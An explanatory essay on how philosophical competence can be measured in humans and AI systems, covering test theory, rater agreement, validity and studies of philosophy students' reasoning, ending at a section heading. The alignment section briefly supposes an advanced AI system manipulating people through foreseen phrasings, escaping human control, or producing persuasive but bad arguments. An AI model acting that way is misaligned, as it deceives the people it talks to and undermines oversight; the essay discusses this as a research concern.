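# Measuring competence at philosophical reasoning in humans and AI systems

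## What it would mean to measure philosophical competence

Philosophical competence is skill at finding, judging and constructing arguments on questions such as whether people have free will, what makes an action right, or how a rational agent should choose when someone has already predicted the choice. Researchers have tried for decades to measure this skill, or something close to it. Psychologists have given philosophers and non-philosophers the same puzzles and compared their answers. Educators have written tests of critical thinking, often to find out whether college improves it. More recently, AI researchers have scored language models on how well they judge philosophical arguments and on whether their stated opinions are consistent with one another.

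The difficulty throughout is that a mathematics test comes with an answer key, and nobody has an answer key for free will.

### Conceptual questions

In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) call questions of this sort "conceptual", meaning that nobody has realistic access to a correct answer or a widely accepted method for reaching one, but people can still make progress by considering and debating arguments.

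Whether humans have free will is a conceptual question. Cooper and colleagues use the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, as an example of a non-conceptual one. Mathematicians have failed to prove it for more than 150 years, but they have always agreed that a proof or disproof that other mathematicians could check would settle it. So a question can be hard and unsolved without being conceptual. A question can also lack a correct answer without being conceptual. Whether coriander tastes good is an example, because arguing about it is unproductive.

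Real problems often combine conceptual questions with logical ones. Someone designing an election has to ask what properties a voting rule should have, which is a conceptual question, and whether a given list of those properties is self-contradictory, which a logician can work out. People designing a test of conceptual reasoning, in philosophy or anywhere else, therefore have to be careful about which part of a problem each item tests.

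The second property is a substantive claim that one could reject, though most philosophers don't. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, David Bourget and David Chalmers asked philosophers, who have a stake in the answer, whether there is any philosophical progress. According to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, 42% of those who answered chose or leaned towards "a lot", 47% "a little" and 4% "none".

### Why expert opinion cannot serve as the answer key

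Marking experts' answers as correct does not make up for the missing answer key in philosophy, although medical examiners do roughly this when they write questions on contested diagnoses. The best evidence of why it fails in philosophy is the same survey, which 1,785 philosophers completed.

Philosophers surveyed about normative ethics, the study of what makes actions right, could endorse more than one theory. Of these, 37% endorsed virtue ethics, which starts from good character; 32% endorsed deontology, which starts from duties; and 31% endorsed consequentialism, which looks only at outcomes. If an examiner marked the most popular answer as correct, 63% of the philosophers would get the question wrong.

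Another example is Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory. You can take a closed box alone, or take both it and an open box that holds a thousand dollars. A predictor with an excellent record has already put a million dollars in the closed box if it predicted you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted you would take both. The contents are now fixed. According to PhilPeople, 39% of respondents favoured taking two boxes and 31% favoured taking one, with most of the rest giving some other answer. Another 714 respondents skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough to answer it.

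Restricting the answer key to specialists still leaves someone to decide who the specialists are. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asks why academic decision theorists and those on the forum "disagree so much". Both groups have thought about Newcomb's problem for years.

Philosophers mostly agree on some questions, but an answer key based on their agreement would be a poor measure of competence. About 80% accept that an external world exists and that we can know about it, but a first-year student who has never heard of scepticism would say the same, so the question would not distinguish skilled philosophers from beginners. Where the majority view is less obvious, the key would penalize able dissenters, who may have understood the majority's argument and found a flaw in it.

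Scoring people on how closely their opinions match the full distribution of expert opinion, rather than the most popular answer, would measure their knowledge of what philosophers think. It would be an especially poor test for a language model, since the survey results are public and a model could reproduce them without reasoning about the questions. Bourget and Chalmers do not offer the results as a guide to philosophical truth, because they do not know whether philosophy tends to converge on it.

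### Why people working on AI want the measurement

Much of the recent interest comes from AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as the people responsible for them intend. Joe Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (January 2026) connects alignment to philosophy by describing how philosophers work. They propose an analysis of a concept, such as knowledge as "justified true belief", and test it on strange cases. For example, someone who glances at a stopped clock that happens to show the right time has a justified true belief, but it may not be knowledge. Philosophers then revise the analysis or give up their intuition about the case until the two fit together tolerably well, a state they call reflective equilibrium.

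Carlsmith sees this as very similar to a problem that machine learning researchers already have. They train a system on one range of inputs and need it to behave well on inputs outside that range. Similarly, our ordinary use of a word like "honest" covers familiar cases, and we use philosophy to extend it to unfamiliar ones. AI systems that guide their conduct by human concepts will have to extend those concepts to many unfamiliar cases.

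His main example is manipulation. An advanced system talking to a person might be able to foresee how the person will react to each way of phrasing something. Human practice offers little guidance on which phrasings are manipulative, since no parent or advertiser has ever had that much foresight. The system can't always ask, because the situation may be too complicated to explain or there may be no time. Worse, if the system can tell that one phrasing of the question will get a yes and another will get a no, then asking raises the same problem of which phrasings are manipulative.

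It takes no subtle philosophy to recognize that the most dangerous conduct, such as killing people or escaping from human control, is bad, and a system that is unsure about a lesser matter can often check with its users. Carlsmith claims only that some important cases fit neither description, and does not conclude that anyone must solve philosophy before building advanced AI.

Carlsmith splits what these cases require into two parts. Capability is being good at the kind of philosophy that humans would endorse on reflection, and disposition is actually doing that kind of philosophy when the occasion arises. He expects capability to come eventually with general progress in AI, so he worries more about disposition. The distinction matters for measurement because a high exam score is evidence about capability but only weak evidence about disposition. An exam prompts the model to reason philosophically.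 A model that takes apart a bad argument when a researcher tells it to rate the argument may let the same argument pass when a confident user brings it up over some practical matter.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work on cryptography and for long-standing writing on AI safety, worries more about capability, or at least about its timing. Dai's *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* compares philosophy to hands, which image generators of the time drew badly, with six fingers or two thumbs, even when the rest of the picture was excellent. Philosophy is difficult for AI partly for the same reasons. Good training examples are scarce, they make up a small part of the data, and much of what is called philosophy is unhelpful. But hands are easier to fix, because anyone can see that a hand has six fingers, and a developer who needs more pictures of hands can take them. Nobody can produce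 good philosophy on demand, and it is hard to recognize when a system has got better at it. Dai noted in a later comment that AI-generated hands had improved a lot, as one would expect of a problem with quick feedback.

One reader made a harsher claim in the comments, that there are no clear examples of good philosophy that anyone could collect into a training set. Dai was unsure whether the examples do not exist or are merely hard to find. Another reader doubted that the problem was urgent, because people would notice if their AI systems were bad at philosophy and would not hand over important decisions to them, just as nobody would employ an AI mathematician that was bad at mathematics. Dai replied that technology may advance faster than human wisdom anyway, and that systems optimized for persuasion could produce bad arguments that people have no defence against. Dai's reply seems right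 to me about whether people would notice, since they notice bad mathematics because they can check it, and it is still in question whether they would notice bad philosophy.

The research organisation Forethought has since interviewed Dai on whether the wisdom of leading AI systems must lag dangerously behind their skill in coding, mathematics and science. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same gap. Training relies on plentiful data and reliable feedback, so models tend to be worse at tasks that nobody can verify, and much of the work of reducing AI risk consists of such tasks. To improve models at these tasks in particular, developers first need a way to measure improvement.

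### The sceptic's case

A sceptic can grant all of this and still deny that there is anything to measure. A mathematics test ranks one student above another because the first got more answers right. Without right answers, the ranking rests only on the markers' opinions, and a high score means that the test-taker reasons in a way the markers like. Agreement among the markers proves little, because they had similar teachers and read the same journals, and astrologers from the same school would agree too.

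Some people who are hopeful about AI philosophy concede part of this. Carlsmith speaks of "human-like" rather than correct philosophy because he thinks there may be no objectively right way to extend a moral concept to a new case, and different humans might extend it differently even after long reflection. *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest essay for Forethought by the pseudonymous Bentham's Bulldog, raises the possibility that the ideal Kantian is neither better nor worse at philosophy than the ideal utilitarian. If so, even unlimited gains in competence might not bring Kantians and utilitarians closer to agreement.

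But that last possibility is a problem for using competence to find the truth, and not much of one for measuring competence, since both philosophers in that case are very good. Bentham's Bulldog therefore proposes that philosophers grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning and not on whether they agree with the grader, unless a conclusion is so wrong that the reasoning must have been badly flawed.

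Philosophical reasoning can also be right or wrong in more ways than the sceptic allows. Suppose someone argues that every event has a prior cause, and that therefore nobody is responsible for anything. The argument lacks a premise: that prior causes rule out responsibility. Philosophers disagree about whether this premise is true, but both sides can agree that the argument needs it, and can check whether a reader notices the gap. Cooper and colleagues build their dataset on the idea that arguments are easier to judge than conclusions, though how far that holds is an empirical question. Spotting a missing premise is relatively easy. It is harder to judge how much weight an intuition deserves, or whether an objection is deep or merely clever, and the sceptic may turn out to be right about those judgments.

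A score means nothing without agreement, but as the astrologers show, agreement is not enough. There must also be evidence from outside the group of people who agree. Psychologists have had to meet both requirements for a century, because they too measure things that have no answer key, such as anxiety or intelligence, and the rest of the subject depends on their tools.

### Scores, error and reliability

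Classical test theory starts from a simple equation. An observed score X is the sum of a true value T and an error E:

X = T + E

The true value here is only the average score a person would get over many repetitions of the test. It need not be the person's philosophical competence, or anything else of interest. The error is whatever pushes a particular score above or below that average, such as a lucky guess, a bad night's sleep, or a lenient marker.

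If the errors are unrelated to the true values, the variance of the observed scores (their spread, in squared units) is the variance of T plus the variance of E. Reliability is the share that comes from T:

reliability = variance of T ÷ variance of X

Reliability ranges from 0, when scores reflect only error, to 1, when they contain no error. Researchers can't observe the true score T directly, so they estimate reliability by measuring twice and checking how well the results match. They can give the same test on two days, compare two halves of one test, or use two markers.

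A test's reliability depends on the group of people taking it. If the error variance is 1 and the true scores in a mixed group have a variance of 4, reliability is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. Among professional philosophers, who differ less from one another, the true variance might be only 1, and the same test would have a reliability of 0.5.

Unreliable scores also hide real relationships. Random errors in two tests do nothing to make the scores move together, but they do widen the spread of each, and so the observed correlation comes out smaller than the true one. Psychologists call this attenuation, and its size follows from the two reliabilities:

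observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first test × reliability of second test)

Suppose that skill at judging arguments has a true correlation of 0.8 with skill at formal logic, and that the tests of the two have reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.8. The correlation in the data will be about 0.51, which is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of 0.5 × 0.8 (about 0.63). The share of variance that the two have in common, which is the square of the correlation, will appear to be 26% instead of 64%. A researcher who finds a weak correlation with a noisy test can't tell at once whether the two skills are barely related or the test is bad. Dividing the observed correlation by the same square root corrects for this attenuation, but the result depends on the reliability estimates, and if those are too low, the corrected figure will be too high.

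Adding markers makes ratings more reliable. If one marker's ratings have a reliability of 0.5, the average rating from four equally good markers who work independently has a reliability of 0.8, because their errors partly cancel. Averaging does not remove an error that all four share. If every marker overrates fluent prose, the average will overrate it too, even if its reliability is high.

### Agreement between raters

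When a score depends on someone's judgment, the main problem is whether another person would have judged the same way. The percentage of agreement between two raters is misleading, because raters who call nearly everything "good" will often agree even if they haven't read the work. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for the agreement expected by chance.

Say two raters sort 100 arguments into good and bad. Each calls 70 of them good, and they agree on 80:

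| | Second rater: good | Second rater: bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater: good | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| First rater: bad | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

If they had sorted at random, but kept to their habit of calling 70% good, both would have said "good" with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both "bad" with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Chance agreement is therefore 0.58. Kappa is the agreement they achieved beyond chance, divided by the most they could have achieved beyond chance:

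kappa = (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) = 0.22 ÷ 0.42 ≈ 0.52

So the raters' 80% agreement is only about halfway from chance to perfect agreement. The same 80% can produce very different kappas. If each rater called 50 of the 100 arguments good, chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa would be 0.60. If each called 90 good, chance agreement would be 0.82 and kappa would be about −0.11. The raters would have agreed less often than expected by chance, and would not have agreed on a single bad argument. A kappa is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many of the items were good.

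Ratings on a scale require other statistics. The intraclass correlation is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from real differences between the rated items, rather than from differences between raters or from noise. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters, with missing ratings, and for categories as well as scales.

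### Validity when there is no criterion

Reliable scores can still measure the wrong thing. Four markers who all reward fluent prose produce a dependable measure of fluency. A score is valid if it supports the interpretation people give it. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), by the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, is the classic treatment of validity for cases without a standard of correctness.

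If you want to know whether an aptitude test predicts success in flight school, you wait and see who passes. Cronbach and Meehl were interested in traits for which nothing so definite exists. They called such a trait a construct: an attribute that people are supposed to have and that their test performance is supposed to reflect. Since no single observation reveals it, the researcher has to spell out a theory of how the construct relates to other things, derive predictions about how scores should behave if the test measures it, and check them. When a prediction fails, either the test or the theory is at fault, and it may take further studies to find out which. (Michael Kane later made this into a general scheme for arguing from scores to their uses.)

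One kind of prediction concerns how known groups will score. Cronbach and Meehl's example was a scale of attitudes towards the church, which its makers checked by comparing church members with people who did not go to church. Churchgoing isn't the same as a favourable attitude, but if the two groups had scored alike, nobody would have had reason to trust the scale. Similarly, professional philosophers should score higher than other people on a test of philosophical competence. Such a gap would support the test, but not conclusively, since philosophers also differ from other people in schooling, vocabulary and probably general intelligence, and many of those differences existed before they read any philosophy (a selection effect).

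Another kind of evidence is whether test scores predict things outside the test that the skill should affect. A student's score might predict the quality of a thesis written two years later, as judged by examiners who never saw the score. An AI system's score might predict whether researchers who work with its arguments find more of the mistakes in their own. But if the same sort of philosopher marks both the test and the thesis, the markers' shared taste could explain the correlation as well as the student's skill could.

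Scores should also correlate with scores on tests of similar skills, especially tests in a different format, which psychologists call convergent evidence. They should correlate much less with things the test is not supposed to measure, which is called discriminant evidence. For philosophical competence, those things would include vocabulary, the length of the answers, and agreement with the markers' own opinions. If a test of argument correlates 0.7 with vocabulary and 0.3 with another test of argument, it is probably a vocabulary test. Attenuation complicates these comparisons too. A low correlation with vocabulary is reassuring only if both tests are reliable, because a score that is mostly noise will correlate weakly with everything.

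## Do philosophers score higher on general reasoning tests?

The known-groups method checks a test by comparing groups that ought to differ, as in Cronbach and Meehl's example of churchgoers. If professional philosophers scored no higher on average than first-year students on a new test of argument, most people would conclude that the test was flawed.

If philosophers score no higher than first-year students on a reasoning test, researchers could blame the test, but they could equally conclude that something is wrong with philosophy. Blaming the test assumes that philosophers argue better than the students, and if the evidence for that is their scores on similar tests, the reasoning is circular. If philosophers do score higher, researchers can't use the result to show both that the test works and that the training works. Chess researchers avoid this problem because strong players have beaten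 weaker ones in recorded games, so a psychologist who invents a test of chess skill knows in advance who should do well on it. Philosophers, by contrast, get their degrees and jobs because other philosophers think well of their work.

One approach is to start with a test that people already trust for other reasons. US universities use standardized admission tests because the scores predict how students will do academically. Since the 1980s, philosophers have pointed out that their students do remarkably well on these tests, and departments advertise this to attract students. An essay in Quillette (2017) compared such advertising to selling a product that nobody has shown to work.

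### A comparison of 649,511 students

The largest study is *Studying Philosophy Does Make People Better Thinkers* (Prinzing and Vazquez, 2025). It uses surveys that the Higher Education Research Institute at the University of California, Los Angeles gave to students at the start of their first year and the end of their last. The full sample has 649,511 students at 804 US colleges and universities, including 4,843 who majored in philosophy.

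New students reported their scores on the SAT, the college admissions test. Graduating students reported any scores they had on the GRE, which graduate schools use, and the LSAT, which law schools use. The institute collected GRE and LSAT scores only from the classes of 1994 to 2004, which had 392,858 students. Most undergraduates take neither test, so the full sample is much larger than the number of students with GRE or LSAT scores. The institute instead asked the 122,352 students in the classes of 2010 onwards about their habits of thought in both surveys.

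Prinzing and Vazquez then estimated how much higher philosophy majors score than other majors with the same SAT scores, allowing for differences between colleges. For the questions about habits, they adjusted for the answers the same students gave in their first year. Family income, schooling and parents' education mostly have their effect before college, so these adjustments should remove much of their influence, even if nobody measured them.

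| Measure | Philosophy majors | Other majors | Gap in standard deviations | Rank of philosophy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRE Verbal (out of 800) | 573 | 540 | 0.48 | 1st of 57 |
| LSAT (out of 180) | about 157 | about 155 | 0.35 | 1st of 57 |
| GRE Quantitative | – | – | no significant gap | 30th of 57 |
| Habits of Mind (self-report) | – | – | 0.24 | 1st of 62 |
| Pluralistic Orientation (self-report) | – | – | 0.21 | 6th of 62 |

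The rankings leave out majors with fewer than 200 students.

The self-reports are the weakest part of this evidence. The Habits of Mind questions ask students how often they do things such as support their opinions with a logical argument. A commenter on *Studying Philosophy Makes People Better Thinkers*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, pointed out that philosophy students learn they are supposed to do this. Four years of philosophy could therefore change how students describe themselves even if it doesn't change how they think.

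### What 0.48 is a fraction of

A standardized mean difference is the gap between two averages divided by a standard deviation, so a gap of 33 points and a standardized difference of 0.48 imply a standard deviation of about 69 points (33 ÷ 0.48). That is too small to be the standard deviation for everyone who took the test, which was roughly 115 for GRE verbal scores on the 200 to 800 scale used in those years. Dividing the gap by 115 gives a standardized difference of about 0.29.

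Prinzing and Vazquez do not say which standard deviation they divided by, but 69 is about what one would expect among students with the same SAT scores. If two tests correlate at r, the standard deviation on one test among people with the same score on the other is √(1 − r²) times the overall standard deviation. A correlation of 0.8 is plausible for two verbal tests. The multiplier is then √(1 − 0.64) = 0.6, which reduces an overall standard deviation of 115 to 69.

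Both figures are legitimate, but they use different comparison groups. If scores follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.48 puts the average philosophy major above about 68% of other majors with the same SAT scores. A gap of 0.29 would move someone from the middle of all test-takers to about the 61st percentile. The LSAT gap also shrinks when compared with the spread among all test-takers. A two-point gap with an effect size of 0.35 implies a standard deviation of about 6, but the standard deviation for all test-takers is about 10, which reduces the effect size to about 0.2. Readers who see 0.48 described by its conventional label, a "medium-sized effect", will probably assume the comparison is with all test-takers.

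### Whether the adjustment is enough

The same data show that students who chose philosophy already differed from other students, so raw comparisons of majors can't show the effect of teaching. A student who scored one standard deviation higher on SAT Verbal had 57% higher odds of majoring in philosophy. Fewer than eight students in a thousand majored in it overall, so 57% higher odds means about 12 in a thousand. Students who reported better habits of mind as freshmen were also more likely to choose philosophy, while SAT Math made no significant difference. The study's conclusion depends on whether controlling for SAT scores is enough to remove these selection effects.

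Adjusting for SAT scores can't completely remove earlier differences in ability, because the SAT is a noisy measure of ability. Suppose that philosophy majors arrive at college with verbal ability worth 50 points more than other students', which is roughly what the 57% figure implies, and that studying philosophy adds nothing. If the SAT has a reliability of 0.9, the adjustment removes about 45 of the 50 points, and the remaining 5 look like an effect of philosophy. If the reliability is only two-thirds, about 17 points remain. Noise could therefore account for some of the 33 points, but it would have to be implausibly large to account for all of them.

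Prinzing and Vazquez themselves raise a more serious problem, which is that the LSAT has a section on logical reasoning and the SAT does not. Adjusting for SAT scores therefore doesn't account for the ability of someone who is good at logical puzzles at 18 but has an average vocabulary. If people like that tend to choose philosophy, their LSAT scores will make it look as if philosophy taught them logic. Prinzing and Vazquez suggest giving students the same test at the start and end of college.

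Prinzing and Vazquez did check another way selection could produce the result. Perhaps only the best philosophy majors take the GRE or LSAT, while more average students take them in other subjects. If so, SAT scores should be a stronger predictor of who takes these tests among philosophy majors than among other students. They found no such difference, although philosophy majors were about three and a half times as likely as others to take the LSAT. But this check can detect only selection on what the SAT measures. Neither the check nor the adjustment would account for philosophy majors who decide on law school because they did unusually well in a logic class.

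Another analysis, in an appendix, gave nearly the same results by a different method. It estimated each student's probability of majoring in philosophy from SAT scores, sex, race, religion, family income, politics, parents' education and some other facts, then reweighted the students so that philosophy majors and other students had similar backgrounds. The estimated effects were about 30 points on GRE Verbal and 2 on the LSAT. This makes it unlikely that family income or politics explains the gap, but the method doesn't adjust for traits that the surveys didn't measure.

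The harshest criticism came from a pseudonymous commenter on Daily Nous, who wrote that economists no longer take this kind of baseline adjustment seriously as evidence of causation. The commenter pointed out that if future philosophy majors tried less hard than other students on the SAT but equally hard on the GRE, they would seem to have improved. This is possible, but students who make little effort on a test usually make little effort on the math too, and philosophy majors made no unusual gain on GRE Quantitative. An explanation of the gap therefore has to be specific to words and arguments. Better teaching fits, as does a growing interest in reading difficult prose, which might lead a student to philosophy and would raise verbal scores in any major.

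All the scores are also self-reported. In the comments on Daily Nous' *How to Show that Studying Philosophy Improves Thinking Skills*, Chris Surprenant of the University of New Orleans said that students lie about their academic records, and that he had confirmed this in large projects of his own. He added that this matters only if philosophy students exaggerate more than others, and he saw no reason to think that they do. He was more bothered by how it looks for the American Philosophical Association's own journal to publish such a result. Vazquez and Prinzing (2025) disclose in *Studying philosophy does make people better thinkers*, an article for a general audience, that the association also paid for the research.

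Random assignment would settle most of this, but Prinzing and Vazquez doubt that anyone could persuade many freshmen to choose their major by coin toss. David Wallace, another commenter, suggested paying them. A university could offer a bonus of perhaps $1,000 to anyone who registers for a philosophy course, aiming for twice as many applicants as places. It would admit students by lottery and later test both those admitted and those turned away. Or it could offer likely philosophy majors $50,000 each to accept a coin toss, and those who got heads would pledge never to take another philosophy course. The lottery is more realistic, but it would test the effect of one course instead of a whole degree. For now, the 2025 study is fairly good evidence that studying philosophy raises verbal scores a little, and weaker evidence that it improves logical reasoning.

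### Philosophers and trick questions

Another line of research uses questions with a tempting wrong answer. The psychologist Shane Frederick published the three-question Cognitive Reflection Test in 2005. In its best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think of 10 cents, which would make the bat alone cost $1.10. Correct answers are supposed to show that a person questions first impressions, which philosophers also claim to do.

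*Philosophical Temperament* (Livengood et al., 2010) reports results from more than 4,000 people who took the Cognitive Reflection Test. People with training in philosophy did better than people with the same level of education in other subjects. The study could not determine whether philosophy makes people reflective or reflective people take up philosophy, and the researchers called for a study that followed students over time.

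*Great Minds Do Not Think Alike* (Byrd, 2022) found the same pattern. Byrd recruited 705 people, mostly through philosophy blogs and a mailing list and partly through an online labour market. They averaged 2.26 correct answers on the original three questions, against 1.98 for a sample of Yale students and 1.39 for online workers in an earlier study by other researchers. Across Byrd's two studies and the different versions of the test, the correlation between graduate coursework in philosophy and correct answers ranged from 0.14 to 0.38, so the two share between 2% and 14% of their variance.

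High scores on the test might partly reflect familiarity with it or skill at arithmetic. The test is famous, and in Byrd's earlier study 28% of participants had seen questions from it and 13% knew answers. It also involves arithmetic, and scores on it correlate closely with scores on ordinary mathematics tests. So Byrd added 14 less familiar questions, most of which needed no mathematics. One asks whether "roses are flowers" follows from "all flowers have petals" and "roses have petals". It doesn't follow, even though it is true. Among people with advanced training in philosophy, those who had studied it longer did better on the new questions, so familiarity and arithmetic don't seem to fully explain the results.

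Even so, most of the difference may exist before anyone studies philosophy. In *Does Studying Philosophy Make People Better Thinkers?* (2024), Prinzing and Vazquez gave a four-question variant of the test to 157 students at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill in the first week of an introductory philosophy course. Most had probably never studied the subject. The students gave more correct answers than every group of US adults in the comparison data, including people with graduate and professional degrees. Prinzing and Vazquez concluded that the difference in reflection between philosophers and others is probably due mainly or entirely to selection.

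That conclusion goes somewhat beyond their data. Chapel Hill is a selective university, and its chemistry students might have beaten the general population by just as much in their first week. To show that philosophy attracts reflective people, you would have to compare the philosophy students with their classmates. A 2014 study that Prinzing and Vazquez review made a similar comparison using a test of critical thinking. Students in a philosophy class outscored students in psychology classes at both the start and the end of the semester, and neither group improved significantly.

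The setting may also affect scores. Prinzing and Vazquez considered whether sitting in a philosophy classroom might have made the students more reflective, but thought it unlikely because the students had spent so little time there. However, Byrd (2025) found in *Reflection-Philosophy Order Effects and Correlations Across Samples* that people did better on a reflection test when they had just made decisions about philosophical thought experiments. If a few thought experiments can raise the score, then it partly reflects what someone was doing just before the test.

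The test also stops distinguishing between people at the top of its range. When Prinzing and Vazquez reanalysed Byrd's data, people who had studied philosophy did much better than others at lower levels of education, but philosophers with doctorates did no better than people with doctorates or professional degrees in other fields, and both groups got nearly everything right. Only 212 of the 678 people in that analysis had not studied philosophy, and only a fraction of those had doctorates, so a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed. Still, a test on which philosophers score close to the maximum can't show how they differ from one another, which a test of philosophical competence would have to do.

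Byrd's results also make it harder to treat reflection as a measure of philosophical competence. In the 2019 data, correct answers on the new questions correlated at −0.35 with belief in God. Perhaps careful thinkers tend to find the arguments for atheism better, or perhaps correct answers and disbelief both go with some third trait. A test that favours one side of a disputed question needs more defence than one that doesn't, and that defence can't assume an answer to whether God exists.

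### Arguing about everyday questions, and reasoning about cards

The interviews in the psychologist Deanna Kuhn's *The Skills of Argument* (1991) are closer to philosophers' everyday work than trick questions are. Kuhn asked 160 people, from teenagers to people in their sixties, what causes prisoners to return to crime, what causes children to fail in school, and what causes unemployment. Interviewers then asked participants for evidence, for a different theory that someone else might hold, and for how that person might argue against the participant's theory. Many people answered the request for evidence by describing how the cause might operate, which illustrates a theory but gives no reason to believe it. Only about a third consistently came up with an alternative theory.

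Kuhn also interviewed five teachers, five parole officers and five graduate students in philosophy. Parole officers know a lot about prisoners who return to crime, but they argued no better about that topic than about the other two. The philosophy students performed close to perfectly on all three, though they had no special knowledge of any of them.

Kuhn's result is more relevant to philosophical competence than a higher LSAT score, because the participants had to construct arguments on questions that people dispute. But it rests on only five philosophers, whom Kuhn did not interview before they studied philosophy. The scoring also raises the problem of circularity again, since Kuhn gave credit for evidence, alternatives, counterarguments and replies, which philosophy teachers ask for in essays. Readers who already accept these as the marks of good reasoning will see the result as support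 for philosophical training, while sceptics will take it as proof that philosophers have learned the format.

Patricia Cheng and colleagues found in 1986 that even explicit training in logic may not help outside the classroom. They used the selection task, a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. You see four cards showing E, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. Which cards must you turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other? The answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Most people leave out the 7 and choose the 4, although what is behind the 4 doesn't matter.

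A first course in logic teaches the relevant principle, that if P implies Q, then the absence of Q implies the absence of P. Cheng and colleagues tested students before and after a semester of introductory logic and found that their errors on such problems fell by only about 3%, which could easily have been chance. People do far better when the rule is a familiar kind of permission, such as a legal age for drinking alcohol. According to Psychology in Action's *Psychology Classics*, Cheng and Keith Holyoak explained this by proposing that people learn general rules for such situations from experience.

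If a logic course leaves scores unchanged, the known-groups method should make us suspect either the test or the course, and psychologists have suspected both. *Teaching Logic* (1998), a conference paper, reports that experimenters worry that people who solve the realistic versions of the test are using their knowledge of the situation rather than logic. If so, success on those versions is poor evidence of logical skill. A student who fails with the abstract cards may still be able to spot the same mistake in a philosophical argument, where the course gave plenty of practice.

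Training in other fields does seem to improve general reasoning. *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*, by Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett, found that graduate study of psychology and medicine greatly improved reasoning about statistics and confounded variables in everyday problems. Psychology, medicine and law, but not chemistry, also improved reasoning with conditionals, the kind of "if" statement in Wason's puzzle. These students had practised on cases rather than studying formal logic. Much of philosophy is also taught through cases, but the study did not include philosophers.

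### Verbal ability or philosophical competence

The gaps are real, and general intelligence alone doesn't explain the pattern in the 2025 study, since a generally brighter group would also have done better on GRE Quantitative. Verbal ability is a more plausible alternative explanation. Philosophy majors had their largest advantage on GRE Verbal, which in those years included antonyms and analogies that reward a large vocabulary. Their advantage was smaller, by either measure, on the LSAT, whose questions about arguments are much closer to philosophical work. If philosophy mainly taught people to judge arguments, we would expect a larger advantage on the LSAT. The comparison is rough, because different people take the two tests and many prepare intensively for the LSAT, but it suggests that these scores reflect, in good part, skill with difficult prose.

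Philosophers need that skill, but philosophical competence is skill on questions that have no answer key, and all these tests except Kuhn's interviews and the self-reports rely on one. Someone could do very well on the LSAT and still have no idea which of two objections to a theory of free will is deeper. Prinzing and Vazquez (2024) also point out that what people learn in one field often doesn't carry over to others, and that philosophy courses may make students better only at philosophical problems. In that case, a philosopher could be extremely competent and still get an ordinary score on the GRE or any other general reasoning test.

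The known-groups method would be more informative with a test designed to measure philosophical reasoning and a better-chosen comparison group. Researchers could match philosophy graduates with English or law graduates who have the same verbal scores, and ask both groups to find the flaws in unfamiliar philosophical arguments. If the philosophy graduates did no better, the test would probably be measuring verbal ability. If they did do better, researchers would still need to rule out that they had seen similar arguments before, for example by using problems from a debate that was new to everyone.

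## Do philosophers' judgments resist framing and order?

Marking a general reasoning test requires an answer key, but psychologists can also detect errors without one. They describe one case in two wordings, or present two cases in both orders, and check whether people's judgments change. Whatever the right answer is, people's judgment about whether it is wrong to kill one person to save five shouldn't depend on which case they read first. Psychologists call a change caused by the wording a framing effect, and a change caused by the order an order effect.

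In most of these experiments, each participant sees only one version, assigned at random. If 60% of people approve of an action under one wording and 40% under the other, the shift is 20 points, and at least 20% of people would answer differently depending on which version they saw. The true figure could be higher, because shifts in opposite directions cancel out. Researchers can't score individuals this way, because they don't learn how each person would have answered the other version.

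If training in philosophy makes people better at judging cases, the shift should be smaller among philosophers.

### Trolleys in both orders

In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander flips a switch to send it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one. In another version, the bystander can stop it only by pushing a heavy person into its path. On average, people judge pushing to be worse than flipping the switch.

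Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, gave such cases to philosophers, academics in other fields and people outside universities. In every group, more people rated pushing and flipping the switch as morally equal if they read about pushing first. Opinions about pushing are fairly firm, so people who have just condemned it tend to judge flipping the switch more harshly to match, while people who have just approved of the switch seldom go on to approve of pushing. Philosophers' judgments were no more stable than those of the other groups, either here or with pairs such as a drunk driver who hits a tree and one who hits a girl.

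Schwitzgebel and Cushman tried to give philosophers every advantage in their next study, *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015). They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all PhDs, and 921 with graduate degrees in other fields. Participants read two cases in random order: the switch case, and either the pushing case or one in which a lever drops someone through a trapdoor into the trolley's path. They rated each action from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad).

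Order changed ratings of the switch case the most. Its average rating was 3.2 (slightly good) when it came first and 4.2 (slightly bad) when it came second. The share of people who gave switching and pushing the same rating rose from 24% to 45% when pushing came first. For switching and the trapdoor, the share rose from 46% to 70%. These figures combine philosophers and other participants because the analysis found no significant difference between them.

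The order effect may still have differed in size between the two groups. The percentages that Schwitzgebel and Cushman give for parts of the sample imply that philosophers shifted by roughly 14 percentage points and non-philosophers by roughly 27. That difference could be chance (p = 0.08), but the analysis was not very sensitive. It would reliably have detected a difference only if the order effect, as an odds ratio, had been about 2.3 times as large in one group as in the other. (They report a threshold of 1.23, but because of how they coded the groups, it has to be raised to the fourth power for this comparison.) On the 1-to-7 ratings, where they could have detected small differences, they found none. The 2012 results leaned slightly the other way. Philosophers may be slightly less affected by order, but nobody has demonstrated it.

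### "Saved" and "die"

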